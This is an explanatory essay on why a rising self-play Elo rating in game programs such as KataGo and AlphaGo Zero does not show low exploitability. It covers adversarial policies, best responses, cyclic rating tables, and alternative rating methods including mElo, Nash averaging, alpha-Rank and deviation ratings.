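# Why rising self-play Elo does not imply low exploitability

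## Playing strength and worst-case loss

A program that plays a two-player game is strong if it wins most of its games against the opponents it meets. It is safe if even the opponent best suited to beating it gains little. The Go program KataGo is extremely strong but not safe. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he had a head start of two stones (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), describes a program they trained only to beat an earlier version of KataGo. That program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a setting that they estimate to be much stronger than any human, but it loses to human amateurs.

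Developers mostly track playing strength, using a rating computed from game results. Exploitability, a concept from game theory, measures worst-case loss.

### Games, policies and self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. For games that end in a win, a loss or a draw, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) scores these outcomes as 1, 0 and one half. The two players' scores then add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting half a point from each makes the sum zero without changing either player's incentives.

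A policy is a rule for choosing moves that gives a probability to each available move in every situation a player could face. A situation is what the player can see: in Go, the whole board; in poker, the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. A poker policy must therefore use the same probabilities for all deals that look the same to the player. The probabilities matter because, in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, a player who always does the same thing in the same situation is easy to beat.

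In modern game programs, the policy is usually a neural network, often combined with tree search. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) compare the network to a human player's intuition and the search to working out a line in one's head. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly walking down it from the current board. Each walk favours moves with good average results so far and moves that the network rates highly but earlier walks have seldom tried. When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position and the network estimates who is winning there. The search then updates the averages of all the positions along the path with this estimate. After the last walk, the program usually plays the move with the largest branch.

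Visits are the number of positions that a program examines in this way before each move, and they greatly affect how well it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without any search plays like a weak professional, while Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The match with the 97.3% result used 4,096. The same network at 64 visits and at 4,096 visits is therefore effectively two policies, which differ in playing strength and may have different weaknesses.

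KataGo and most similar programs learn through self-play, in which the program plays games against a copy of itself. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search favoured, and its estimate of who is winning toward the actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better training targets. Because both sides are always equally strong, the difficulty rises with the learner's ability, which Gleave and colleagues consider the reason self-play works so well.

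During training, developers save versions of the program, called checkpoints. Wang and colleagues attacked one saved after about 57 million self-play games. A released checkpoint no longer learns, so anyone who can run a copy can practise against it for as long as they like.

### Best responses and equilibrium

The best response to a fixed policy is the opponent policy that scores highest against it. Suppose the first player must announce a policy in advance, including its probabilities but not the individual random choices, and the second player then plays the best response. The first player will want the policy with the best worst-case result. By the minimax theorem, announcing first is no disadvantage, because the result is the same whichever player does it. This result is the game value, which each side can guarantee with perfect play.

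In a win-or-lose game in which the players swap sides, the value is one half. No policy can guarantee more, because two copies of it would then both score above one half against each other, and their scores must add up to one. By the minimax theorem, the value can't be less than one half either. The value can differ from one half when a player plays only one side. For example, Go with 6.5 points of compensation for White has no draws, so the same colour would win every game under perfect play. Swapping colours averages out this advantage.

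A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, pairing one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from a different equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. A single policy can therefore be called an equilibrium policy without naming its partner. *Student of Games* (2021) describes such a policy as perfect defence, meaning that on average it does not lose to any opponent, even one with full knowledge of it. The same paper warns that this guarantee means less in games with more than two players.

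A policy that cannot be exploited can still fail to take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it only breaks even on average, although paper would win every game.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of perfect defence:

exploitability = game value − the policy's score against its best response

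No opponent can gain an advantage over a policy with zero exploitability. In a win-or-lose game with swapped sides, if the best response wins a share *w* of its games, the policy scores 1 − *w*, and its exploitability is ½ − (1 − *w*) = *w* − ½. Exploitability ranges from 0, when the best response wins half its games, to ½, when it wins all of them.

Any opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response does at least as well. If the 97.3% win rate is an average over both colours, KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.473 out of a maximum of 0.5. The exact value cannot be computed because Go has far too many positions to calculate a best response.

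In rock-paper-scissors the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, so that the game value is 0. Take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three pure replies:

| Opponent always plays | Wins against | Loses to | Opponent's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | rock, 50% | scissors, 20% | +0.3 |
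| Rock | scissors, 20% | paper, 30% | −0.1 |
| Scissors | paper, 30% | rock, 50% | −0.2 |

Mixing the replies cannot help the opponent, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the three rows. Paper is the best response, the player scores −0.3 against it, and the exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. (In win-rate units, with a tie as half a win, paper scores 65% and the same weakness comes to 0.15.)

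If half of this player's opponents always play rock and half always play scissors, the player gains 0.1 a game from the first group and 0.2 from the second, for an average of 0.15. Adding an equally large group that always plays paper lowers the average to zero, although the player's strategy has not changed. Its exploitability is 0.3 in both cases, because exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, while a rating is a mean over the opponents met.

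An opponent who always plays paper beats our player by a wide margin but loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. *StratFormer* (2026), which deals with poker programs that adapt to their opponents, makes the general point that a best response can itself become highly exploitable when it rests on a wrong model of the opponent. A program can therefore beat KataGo easily and still lose to amateurs.

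In games where the two seats differ, such as poker, exploitability is usually calculated by adding up what a best response wins from each seat. The game value doesn't need to be known, because its value to one seat is the negative of its value to the other and the two cancel in the sum. Timbers and colleagues call this sum NashConv and divide it by the number of players to get exploitability. According to *StratFormer*, the OpenSpiel software library reports the undivided sum, so two published figures for the same policy can differ by a factor of two.

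Exploitability also doesn't determine which player is better. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is the better player, but both are maximally exploitable, because an opponent who knows the clever line can repeat it in every game. They suggest also measuring how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. This would distinguish between two equally exploitable policies when one has a weakness that is much harder to find.

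### Why self-play looked safe

It was reasonable to expect self-play to produce policies with low exploitability. A program that trains against itself faces an opponent that is trying to win, so it should lose games through any crude weakness and learn to correct it. Wang and colleagues also reasoned that self-play would already have found the easy exploits, and they picked KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to attack.

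There is also a mathematical argument. If self-play settles on a pair of policies that neither side can improve on, that pair is by definition a Nash equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, call equilibria the only outcomes on which rational players can hope to converge through self-play. This does not establish that play will settle, but a convergence result exists for fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play proposed by George Brown in which each player always chooses the best response to the average of the other's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the players' averages converge to an equilibrium.

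In rock-paper-scissors, two players both start with rock and then always play the best reply to the other's past moves. They switch to paper, then to scissors once paper makes up enough of the record, and later back to rock. The switching never stops, but the share of each move in the record approaches one third.

Brown's version treats a whole game as a single choice, which is impractical for games as large as poker. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended the method to games with many moves and kept its convergence guarantee. It also introduced a version that learns from sampled games, which came close to equilibrium in small poker games. Someone who knew these results and watched a Go program improve over millions of games against itself had reason to think its weaknesses were disappearing.

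The theorem's most important condition, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows, is that it guarantees convergence only for the average strategy. In any given round, each fictitious player makes one definite choice, and a player currently choosing paper has an exploitability of 1, even if the average of its past play is close to equilibrium. The average also mattered when Heinrich and Silver trained neural networks on Leduc poker, a toy version of the game with six cards. Their system trained a second network to imitate the average of its own past play, and it approached equilibrium. When the system stored only a recent window of that play, it diverged, as did ordinary reinforcement learning methods.

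KataGo's training departs from the ideal on both counts. The search improves on the network's moves without computing a best response, and the opponent is a copy of the current program instead of an average over its past. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one feature of the network's design as the cause of KataGo's weakness and suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. They conjecture that a program whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning has little reason to explore, and can get stuck with a way of judging positions that works well against itself but fails badly elsewhere.

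## What an Elo rating records and what it leaves out

An Elo rating summarizes a player's results in one number. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and developers now use it to track the progress of most game-playing programs.

### The formula

A rating means something only next to another rating. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

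where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions, so the scale has no natural zero.

After each game, both ratings move:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K scales each rating update. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports that Elo used 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the favourite does win 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel in the long run and the gap stays at 200.

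Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that when all the players in a group have met equally often, their ratings stop changing exactly when each player's total expected score against the group equals its total actual score. The rating therefore records a total, regardless of which opponents the points came from. A program that loses nine games in ten to one opponent can offset those losses by scoring well against the others.

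### Ratings during self-play training

The best-known self-play ratings come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran a tournament between checkpoints from different stages of training, at one second per move. They added one outside program for each of the three games, such as Stockfish for chess. The BayesElo software then found the ratings that best fitted all the results, and the outside program's existing public rating set the zero point of the scale. On the resulting curve, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

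Apart from that one outsider, all the players in the tournament were related to one another. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, likewise rated each new version of their Nim program against earlier versions. In Nim, players take counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. Unlike chess and Go, Nim has a known solution, so they could also check the network's preferred moves against the correct ones.

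Some developers track progress without fitting Elo ratings. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) tracks a Go program's progress by the win rates of its stored past versions against the newest one, which takes less computation.

Others rate each checkpoint against a single fixed opponent. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), checkpoint 900 scored 31% in 100 games against a search-limited version of Stockfish with a benchmark rating of 2,470. The formula converts 31% to a deficit of 139 points, so the checkpoint's rating is 2,331. This rating adds no information to the 31%, which measures only how the checkpoint does against one opponent.

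The same checkpoint rated 2,710 when it searched 400 positions per move instead of 64 and played a stronger Stockfish setting. Between checkpoints 900 and 1020, the rating rose by 16 points at 64 positions per move and fell by 52 at 400. The standard error of a 100-game match is roughly 30 points, so chance could account for both changes.

### Why a rating belongs to its pool

The set of opponents behind a rating is its rating pool. Converting a rating from one pool to another requires a player who belongs to both, and the result can depend heavily on which player is used. Wang and colleagues tried to place one version of AlphaZero on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professional Go players. They summed rating differences along a chain of opponents, which assumes that such differences are additive. Depending on the player who linked the two pools, AlphaZero's rating came out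 at 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174. The highest and lowest figures differ by 639 points, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player would win more than 97% of games.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes a published baseline program at 1,000 points but still describes Elo scores as "highly sensitive to the composition of the tournament pool". Adding redundant or biased players can shift the scores even when the baseline's rating is fixed. The paper gives its Elo scores only as supplementary information, because earlier papers did not publish the full details of their tournaments. It also reports a match in which the new program won every game against AlphaZero. No finite rating gap corresponds to a score of 100%, so any rating difference computed from such a match depends on the fitting method.

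*ShuttleArena* (2026) trains programs to play simulated badminton. It reports the full table of win rates between checkpoints and a fixed set of opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing, and presents the Elo curve as a summary of that table. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always.

### What one number can hold

Elo's formula also works in reverse. Any win rate *p* corresponds to the rating gap that would produce it:

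gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The difference between two players' Elo ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated player wins. A 200-point difference corresponds to a 76% win rate, and a 382-point difference to 90%.

Elo makes the strong assumption that rating gaps add up, which may not hold for real players. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, then A must be rated 400 points above C on this scale, which implies that A beats C 91% of the time.

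Balduzzi and colleagues show that any complete table of results, once converted to log-odds, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each player's rating is the average of its log-odds against everyone in the group, counting zero against itself. The differences between these ratings make up the transitive part, which is the part of the table that one number per player can explain. Subtracting it from the table leaves the cyclic part, which adds up to zero for every player. If a player does better against some opponents than the ratings predict, it therefore does worse against others by the same total amount in log-odds.

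Suppose A beats B 85% of the time, B beats C 85% of the time, and A and C are even. These win rates correspond to Elo gaps of about 300, 300 and 0 points.

| Pairing | Actual gap | Explained by ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B over C | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| A over C | 0 | 200 | −200 |

The average gaps give A a rating of 100, B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −100. What remains is a circle, in which A has an extra 200 points against B, B has them against C, and C has them against A. Elo keeps the ratings and drops the circle, so it expects A to beat C about three-quarters of the time although they are evenly matched. (Elo matches average scores instead of average log-odds, so its own ratings would be slightly closer together, at 86, 0 and −86.)

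Elo predicts every pairing correctly only if the cyclic part is zero, meaning that for any three players, the gap from the first to the third equals the gap from the first to the second plus the gap from the second to the third.

At the other extreme, the circle can be all there is. Let each of three agents beat the next one 90% of the time:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average score |
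|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% |

Every agent's gaps are +382 and −382, which average to zero. All three therefore get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing, although the true win rate is always 90% or 10%. Each agent also has an opponent that beats it 90% of the time, so by the formula for win-or-lose games its exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Three copies of a perfect player would also have equal ratings, but their exploitability would be zero.

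### Adding copies of a player

Suppose we add an identical copy of C to the circle. No agent has changed, but B now has another opponent it usually beats, and A has another it usually loses to. The average scores become 37% for A, 63% for B and 50% for each C. Fitting Elo to the new table puts B 72 points above the two Cs and A 72 points below them. These ratings imply that B beats A 70% of the time, but B actually wins 10%.

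Ratings can go wrong in this way even when the players do not form a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) considers three players, where the first usually beats the other two and the second usually beats the third. The order of strength is clear, but one set of Elo ratings may not fit all three win rates. If the first player wins 55% of its games against each of the others and the second beats the third 95% of the time, Elo rates the second player 77 points above the first. The second player ranks higher because its wins against the third give it a higher total score.

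Copies of a weak player can produce this error in a pool that Elo had ranked correctly. Suppose that player 1 beats both player 2 and a weak player 60% of the time, and player 2 beats the weak player 75% of the time. The ratings then depend on how many copies of the weak player take part:

| Copies of the weak player | Rating of player 1 minus rating of player 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | +12 |
| 2 | −19 |
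| 10 | −85 |

Player 1 beats player 2 60% of the time, so player 2 has an exploitability of at least 0.1. No player in the pool has an edge over player 1, yet player 2 has the higher rating once a second copy is added. If the gaps added up, Elo would fit every pairing exactly and extra copies would not change the ratings, so the distortion comes from the part of the table that Elo leaves out.

Self-play training is prone to this problem because checkpoints saved close together can play almost identically. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the problem can mislead automatic tuning methods that use Elo to decide which agents to keep.

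### Do better formulas close the gap?

Since Elo loses the cyclic part, an obvious remedy is to record it. Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, takes the same table of results as Elo but gives each player a short list of extra numbers besides the rating. In the simplest version there are two extra numbers, which one can picture as a point on a plane. The predicted log-odds for player *i* against player *j* are

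rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

where r is the rating (here in log-odds units) and (x, y) is the point. Swapping the two players flips the sign of the bracket, as it should. In the circle of three, all ratings are zero and the points sit at equal distances around the origin. At the right distance from the origin, the formula gives exactly 90% for each pairing.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat a second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. mElo predicted the right favourite in all three, with win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

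Multidimensional Elo first fixes the ordinary ratings and then models the remainder. Bertrand and colleagues' disc decomposition instead drops the ratings and gives each player two scores, fitted together, a difference that *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) also points out. When the players have a clear order, the two scores translate into strength and consistency, and the predicted log-odds are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. A highly consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably and also loses to stronger ones more reliably. Elo is the special case in which everyone has the same consistency. The extra score is enough to rank players 1 and 2 correctly in examples where Elo reverses them.

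To test the method, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in each table and predicted them from the rest. On an artificial, purely cyclic table, Elo's mean squared error was 0.079 and theirs was below 0.00001. Averaged over tables from many games, their method also beat mElo with fewer numbers per player. On Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, though, adding more numbers did not improve the predictions, and they cannot explain why. All these predictions rely on the players' other results in the table, so they cannot be made for a newcomer with no games.

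**Nash averaging**, the second proposal of Balduzzi and colleagues, handles copies of players. It treats the table as a game in which two people each choose a player, or a random mixture of players, and each person's payoff is the log-odds that their choice beats the other's. It then finds the game's Nash equilibrium, or the one that spreads its weight most evenly if there are several. A player's score is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

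In the circle of three, the mixture gives each agent a third of the weight and all scores are zero. When a second copy of C joins, the two copies split C's third and the scores stay at zero. In the example with the weak player, all the weight goes to player 1, who scores 0. Player 2 and the weak player both score −0.41, a deficit of 70 Elo points. Extra copies of the weak player change nothing. But because only results against player 1 count, the method ranks player 2 and the weak player equal, even though player 2 beats the weak player 75% of the time.

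Nash averaging can also be unstable. Balduzzi and colleagues give a payoff table that combines a cycle with a ranking. All three players' scores stay at zero as the ranking part grows, until it reaches a threshold and one player's score drops by the equivalent of 260 Elo points. The paper also cautions that the method is only as good as its data.

The third method, **α-Rank** (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Everyone in a population starts out playing as the same agent, and occasionally one member switches at random to another agent from the list. Members then compare results and tend to copy whoever scores better, with a parameter α that sets how strong this tendency is. Before the next switch, the new agent either takes over the whole population or dies out. An agent's score is the share of time the population spends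 on it in the long run.

In the circle, with a population of 50 and α at 0.1, the values Omidshafiei and colleagues use to illustrate the method on rock-paper-scissors, a single C takes over a population of As 7.8% of the time, against 2% if imitation were blind. A single A takes over a population of Cs only 0.16% of the time. The population therefore tends to move from A to C, then to B and back to A, and spends a third of its time on each. Like Elo's equal ratings, the score shows that no agent is on top, but the takeover probabilities also show who beats whom, which Elo's ratings do not.

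A second copy of C does change the outcome. When α is large, the population leaves A twice as fast, because two agents can now replace it. The population then spends 20% of its time on A, 40% on B and 20% on each C, which makes B look best.

α-Rank has an advantage in games with more than two players, or where one player's gain is not another's loss, because computing a Nash equilibrium is generally infeasible in those games, while the computation α-Rank needs grows only moderately with the number of possible line-ups. Omidshafiei and colleagues rejected exploitability as a measure of strength, partly because it takes too much computation in large games. They describe their method as a guide to which of the listed agents would survive in the long run.

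*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines some of these advantages in a rating meant to be unaffected by copies of an agent, in games with any number of players and any payoffs. The method considers joint patterns of play among the listed agents in which no player would gain by committing to a single agent in advance. Of these, it picks the one that a player would lose most by leaving. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who switches to it, so it is never above zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the result is the same as Nash averaging apart from a constant, so it adds nothing for chess, Go or two-player poker. The 2026 training papers on chess, Go and badminton described above still use Elo or plain win rates.

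On the circle of three, the five methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it gives each player | Circle of three | With a second copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | a rating | all equal | A −72, B +72, each C 0 |
| Multidimensional Elo | a rating and a point | equal ratings, all pairings predicted correctly | ratings shift, as in Elo |
| Nash averaging | average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture | all 0 | all 0 |
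| α-Rank (large α) | a share of time | one third each | A 20%, B 40%, each C 20% |
| Deviation ratings | payoff change from switching to the player | all 0 | all 0 |

Now suppose somebody could train a fourth agent, D, that beats each of A, B and C 97% of the time, but nobody has done so. The exploitability of A, B and C is then at least 0.47 instead of 0.4, because exploitability is measured against all possible opponents, including those nobody has built. The table stays the same. All five methods use only results between listed players, so their output is the same whether or not D is possible.

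The equilibrium mixture in Nash averaging picks A, B or C at random before each game. It scores exactly 50% against each of them, so its exploitability within the pool is zero. But D beats all three and would beat the mixture 97% of the time, so the mixture's true exploitability is at least 0.47.

If D is built and plays the others, all the methods rank it first. Elo puts D 604 points above the rest, Nash averaging moves all its weight to D, and α-Rank with a large α has the population spend nearly all its time at D. But a rating formula contains no procedure for finding D in the first place.

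Marris and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tested whether their ratings could guide improvement. They started with eight random policies for each player in small games, rated them against one another, replaced the worst quarter with new random policies and repeated the process. They measured progress by searching the entire game tree to compute how much a player could gain by deviating from the population's play to any policy, rather than by using the ratings, which they call "myopic". In a zero-sum game, selecting by average results and selecting by deviation ratings both reduced this gain. In a game that was not zero-sum, only selecting by deviation ratings reduced it. Better ratings can therefore help to select less exploitable policies, but Marris and colleagues could confirm this only because their games were small enough to search completely.

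## How a rating can climb while a weakness stays

Marris and colleagues could check their ratings against a search of the whole game tree. Nobody can do that for Go or chess, so developers judge a training run by its rating curve. The rating games use the same family of players as the training games, so a weakness that the whole family shares can persist throughout training without lowering the rating.

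### The training and rating loop

Many later programs follow the recipe of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to learn Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe four steps, which run in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, at 1,600 visits per move.
2. Training samples positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far off its predictions were.
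3. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saves a new checkpoint.
4. The checkpoint plays 400 games against the best network. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play in step 1.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing, the loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m)

Here z is the result of the game (1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The sum over all moves m compares the search's probability π for each move with the network's probability p.

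The rating curve came from games between networks from different stages of training. It rose smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Silver and colleagues included the results of AlphaGo's matches against human champions because the ratings were unrealistically high without them, an effect they call "self-play bias".

KataGo uses a similar loop. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a version in which a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one to replace it. Volunteers now supply the computing power, and by November 2026 KataGo's training site listed 106 million training games, 2.1 million rating games and 958 networks. A note under the site's rating graph says the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only one another.

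### How a shared weakness escapes

Suppose every version of a program misjudges one kind of position, rating a large group of its own stones as safe when the opponent can capture it. In self-play the opponent is a copy whose search relies on the same network, so it also rates the group as safe and has no reason to steer the game towards such a position. If the position arises by accident, the copy will probably overlook the capture. The player with the vulnerable group then goes on to win, and the result confirms the wrong prediction.

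The update step can't correct an error that never affects a game's result. The loss is an average over positions from recent self-play games, so a position that no game reaches contributes nothing to it.

AlphaGo Zero adds some randomness to vary its games. It samples its first 30 moves in proportion to the search's visit counts, and random noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the network's move preferences at the current position. This helps reveal weaknesses that a single surprising move would expose, but it helps much less when an attack takes several odd moves in a row. If the attack needs five moves, each of which the noise produces once in a hundred tries, all five occur together once in ten billion attempts. Even if each game offered 200 places to begin the attack, the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run would allow only about one billion attempts, so the attack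 would probably never occur.

The rating match in step 4 is no better at exposing the weakness, because the older network has it too. Neither network steers towards the critical positions, so the result depends on the rest of their play.

Go players had noticed such blind spots before anyone trained exploiters against KataGo. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, describes an experiment with a famous problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. Go programs, including KataGo, failed almost completely to understand it. The developers then trained KataGo for another week and started about 70% of its self-play games from the problem or its variations, without telling it which moves were right. After this training, it found most of the surprising tactics that human analysts knew and proposed some new moves. The learning method was much the same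 as before, so ordinary self-play had mainly lacked the relevant positions.

But a failure on a composed problem shows exploitability only if an opponent can reach such a position from the empty board while the program is also choosing moves. In their work on Nim, Zhou and Riis distinguish "champion" play from "expert" mastery, which extends to all legal positions. They found that their self-play networks learned little beyond the positions they met often. A program without expert mastery could still be unexploitable if its gaps lie only in positions it never allows.

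There is direct evidence that a weakness in KataGo survived a long climb in its rating. Wang and colleagues tested their exploiter of the latest network against earlier checkpoints, all playing without search. It did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly against a much earlier one. So most of KataGo's training came after this weakness appeared and did not remove it.

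### A ladder of checkpoints

Suppose a training run produces three checkpoints, and each new one beats the previous one 76% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 200 Elo points, so the third checkpoint is rated 400 points above the first. Someone could still train an exploiter that beats all three 97% of the time.

| Checkpoint | Score against the previous one | Rating | Score against the exploiter | Exploitability |
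|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 3% | at least 0.47 |
| 2 | 76% | 200 | 3% | at least 0.47 |
| 3 | 76% | 400 | 3% | at least 0.47 |

The third checkpoint could be slightly less exploitable than the first, but by 0.03 at most, because exploitability cannot exceed 0.5 on this scale. If the 200-point gaps add up, the third checkpoint beats the first 91% of the time, which makes it a much better player by any ordinary standard.

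Adding the exploiter to the rating pool would barely change the curve. If all four players meet equally often, the fitted ratings place the third checkpoint about 375 points above the first instead of 400. The exploiter ranks first, so anyone reading the full list would notice it. But the checkpoints all lose the same number of games to it, so their order and spacing depend almost entirely on their games against one another.

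A rating curve can also climb without any progress. If a developer rated each new version only against its predecessor, a program that went from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would win every match, and its rating would rise without limit. Matches against older versions reveal this cycling, because the new rock loses to the old paper. KataGo's site mentions this reason for including a variety of networks in its rating games. The precaution does not reveal a weakness that every version shares.

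### What a rare loss costs

Rating games will sometimes stumble on a weakness by accident. To see what this costs, one can differentiate the formula that turns a win rate *p* into a rating gap:

rating change per unit of win rate = 400 / (ln 10 × p(1 − p))

At a 50% win rate, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Elo points. Suppose a checkpoint's weakness makes it lose one rating game in a thousand that it would otherwise have won. Its win rate falls by 0.1 percentage points and its rating by about 0.7 points. If its opponents have the same weakness and run into it just as often, the losses cancel and the rating doesn't fall.

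A drop of 0.7 Elo points, or about 0.1 percentage points in win rate, is too small to detect in KataGo's rating games. The 2.1 million games work out to about 4,500 per network, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.75 percentage points, or 5 Elo points. A developer would need about a million games for a change of 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

An opponent who can force the critical position can exploit the weakness in every game, even if that position comes up in only one self-play game in a thousand. Exploitability reflects the full resulting loss.

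A network can learn from rare positions if they occur in training and its opponent punishes the mistake. After KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from the kind of position that Wang and colleagues' exploiter creates, the exploiter's win rate fell steadily. A weakness can therefore come up too rarely to affect the rating but often enough for training to reduce it, so positions that never occur are the more serious problem.

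### What a rise or a plateau proves

A rising Elo curve gives information about the older program's exploitability, not the newer one's. If a successor beats its predecessor 64% of the time, the predecessor's exploitability is at least 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14. For Elo gains measured in games between the two, the lower bounds on its exploitability are as follows.

| Rating gain | Successor's score | Predecessor's exploitability |
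|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55% | at least 0.05 |
| 100 | 64% | at least 0.14 |
| 200 | 76% | at least 0.26 |
| 400 | 91% | at least 0.41 |

A checkpoint that beats its predecessor can still have an exploitability anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats always playing rock every time, but is just as exploitable. In the ladder above, the rating gains alone show that the first two checkpoints have exploitabilities of at least 0.41 and 0.26, but they don't narrow the range for the third, which the developer would release.

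How much evidence a promotion test gives that a new checkpoint is stronger than the last depends on how strict the test is. AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule let a checkpoint of equal strength through about 2% of the time, so a pass was reasonable evidence of a real gain. KataGo's rule of 100 wins out of 200 lets an equal checkpoint through slightly more than half the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the new network is stronger.

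A flat Elo curve shows only that this training process, with this network and this amount of search, has stopped finding improvements on itself, not that it has reached an equilibrium. A larger network may find more improvements. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero with twice as many layer blocks for 40 days instead of three, and according to KataGo's site, the transformer networks it introduced in 2026 are stronger than all the earlier models. If a new design beats an old one that had levelled off, the old one was exploitable while its curve was flat.

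A rating curve can also be flat because the program is cycling through strategies, since versions that beat one another in a loop get equal ratings.

### Matches against champions

A match against the best human players may seem to be stronger and more independent evidence than ratings within one family of programs. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero but initially trained on human games, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

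If a program loses each game with probability *q*, it wins 60 in a row with probability (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which is below 5% when *q* exceeds 4.9%. Master's 60 straight wins therefore imply, with 95% confidence, a loss rate of at most about 5% against similar opponents playing the same way. Shorter matches give much looser bounds. AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a loss rate as high as 66%.

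The 5% bound does not apply to other opponents, because professionals in such a match try to play good moves rather than test hundreds of strange plans to see which ones the program mishandles. If ordinary play brings out a weakness in one game out of a thousand, there is a 94% chance that it will not appear in 60 games.

Master shows that a highly rated program can still be highly exploitable. Later in 2017, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten it by 89 games to 11, which puts Master's exploitability at about 0.39 or more. The version that had beaten Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo Zero by 100 games to 0. By the same reasoning as for the 60 wins, its exploitability was at least 0.47 with 95% confidence. AlphaGo Zero was a stronger player that had not trained against either program, and an opponent trained to find their faults might have done even better.

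Longer exposure to human players helps reveal weaknesses, but it was not enough for KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals have sparred with the program and used it for analysis since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found before they trained a program to look for them.

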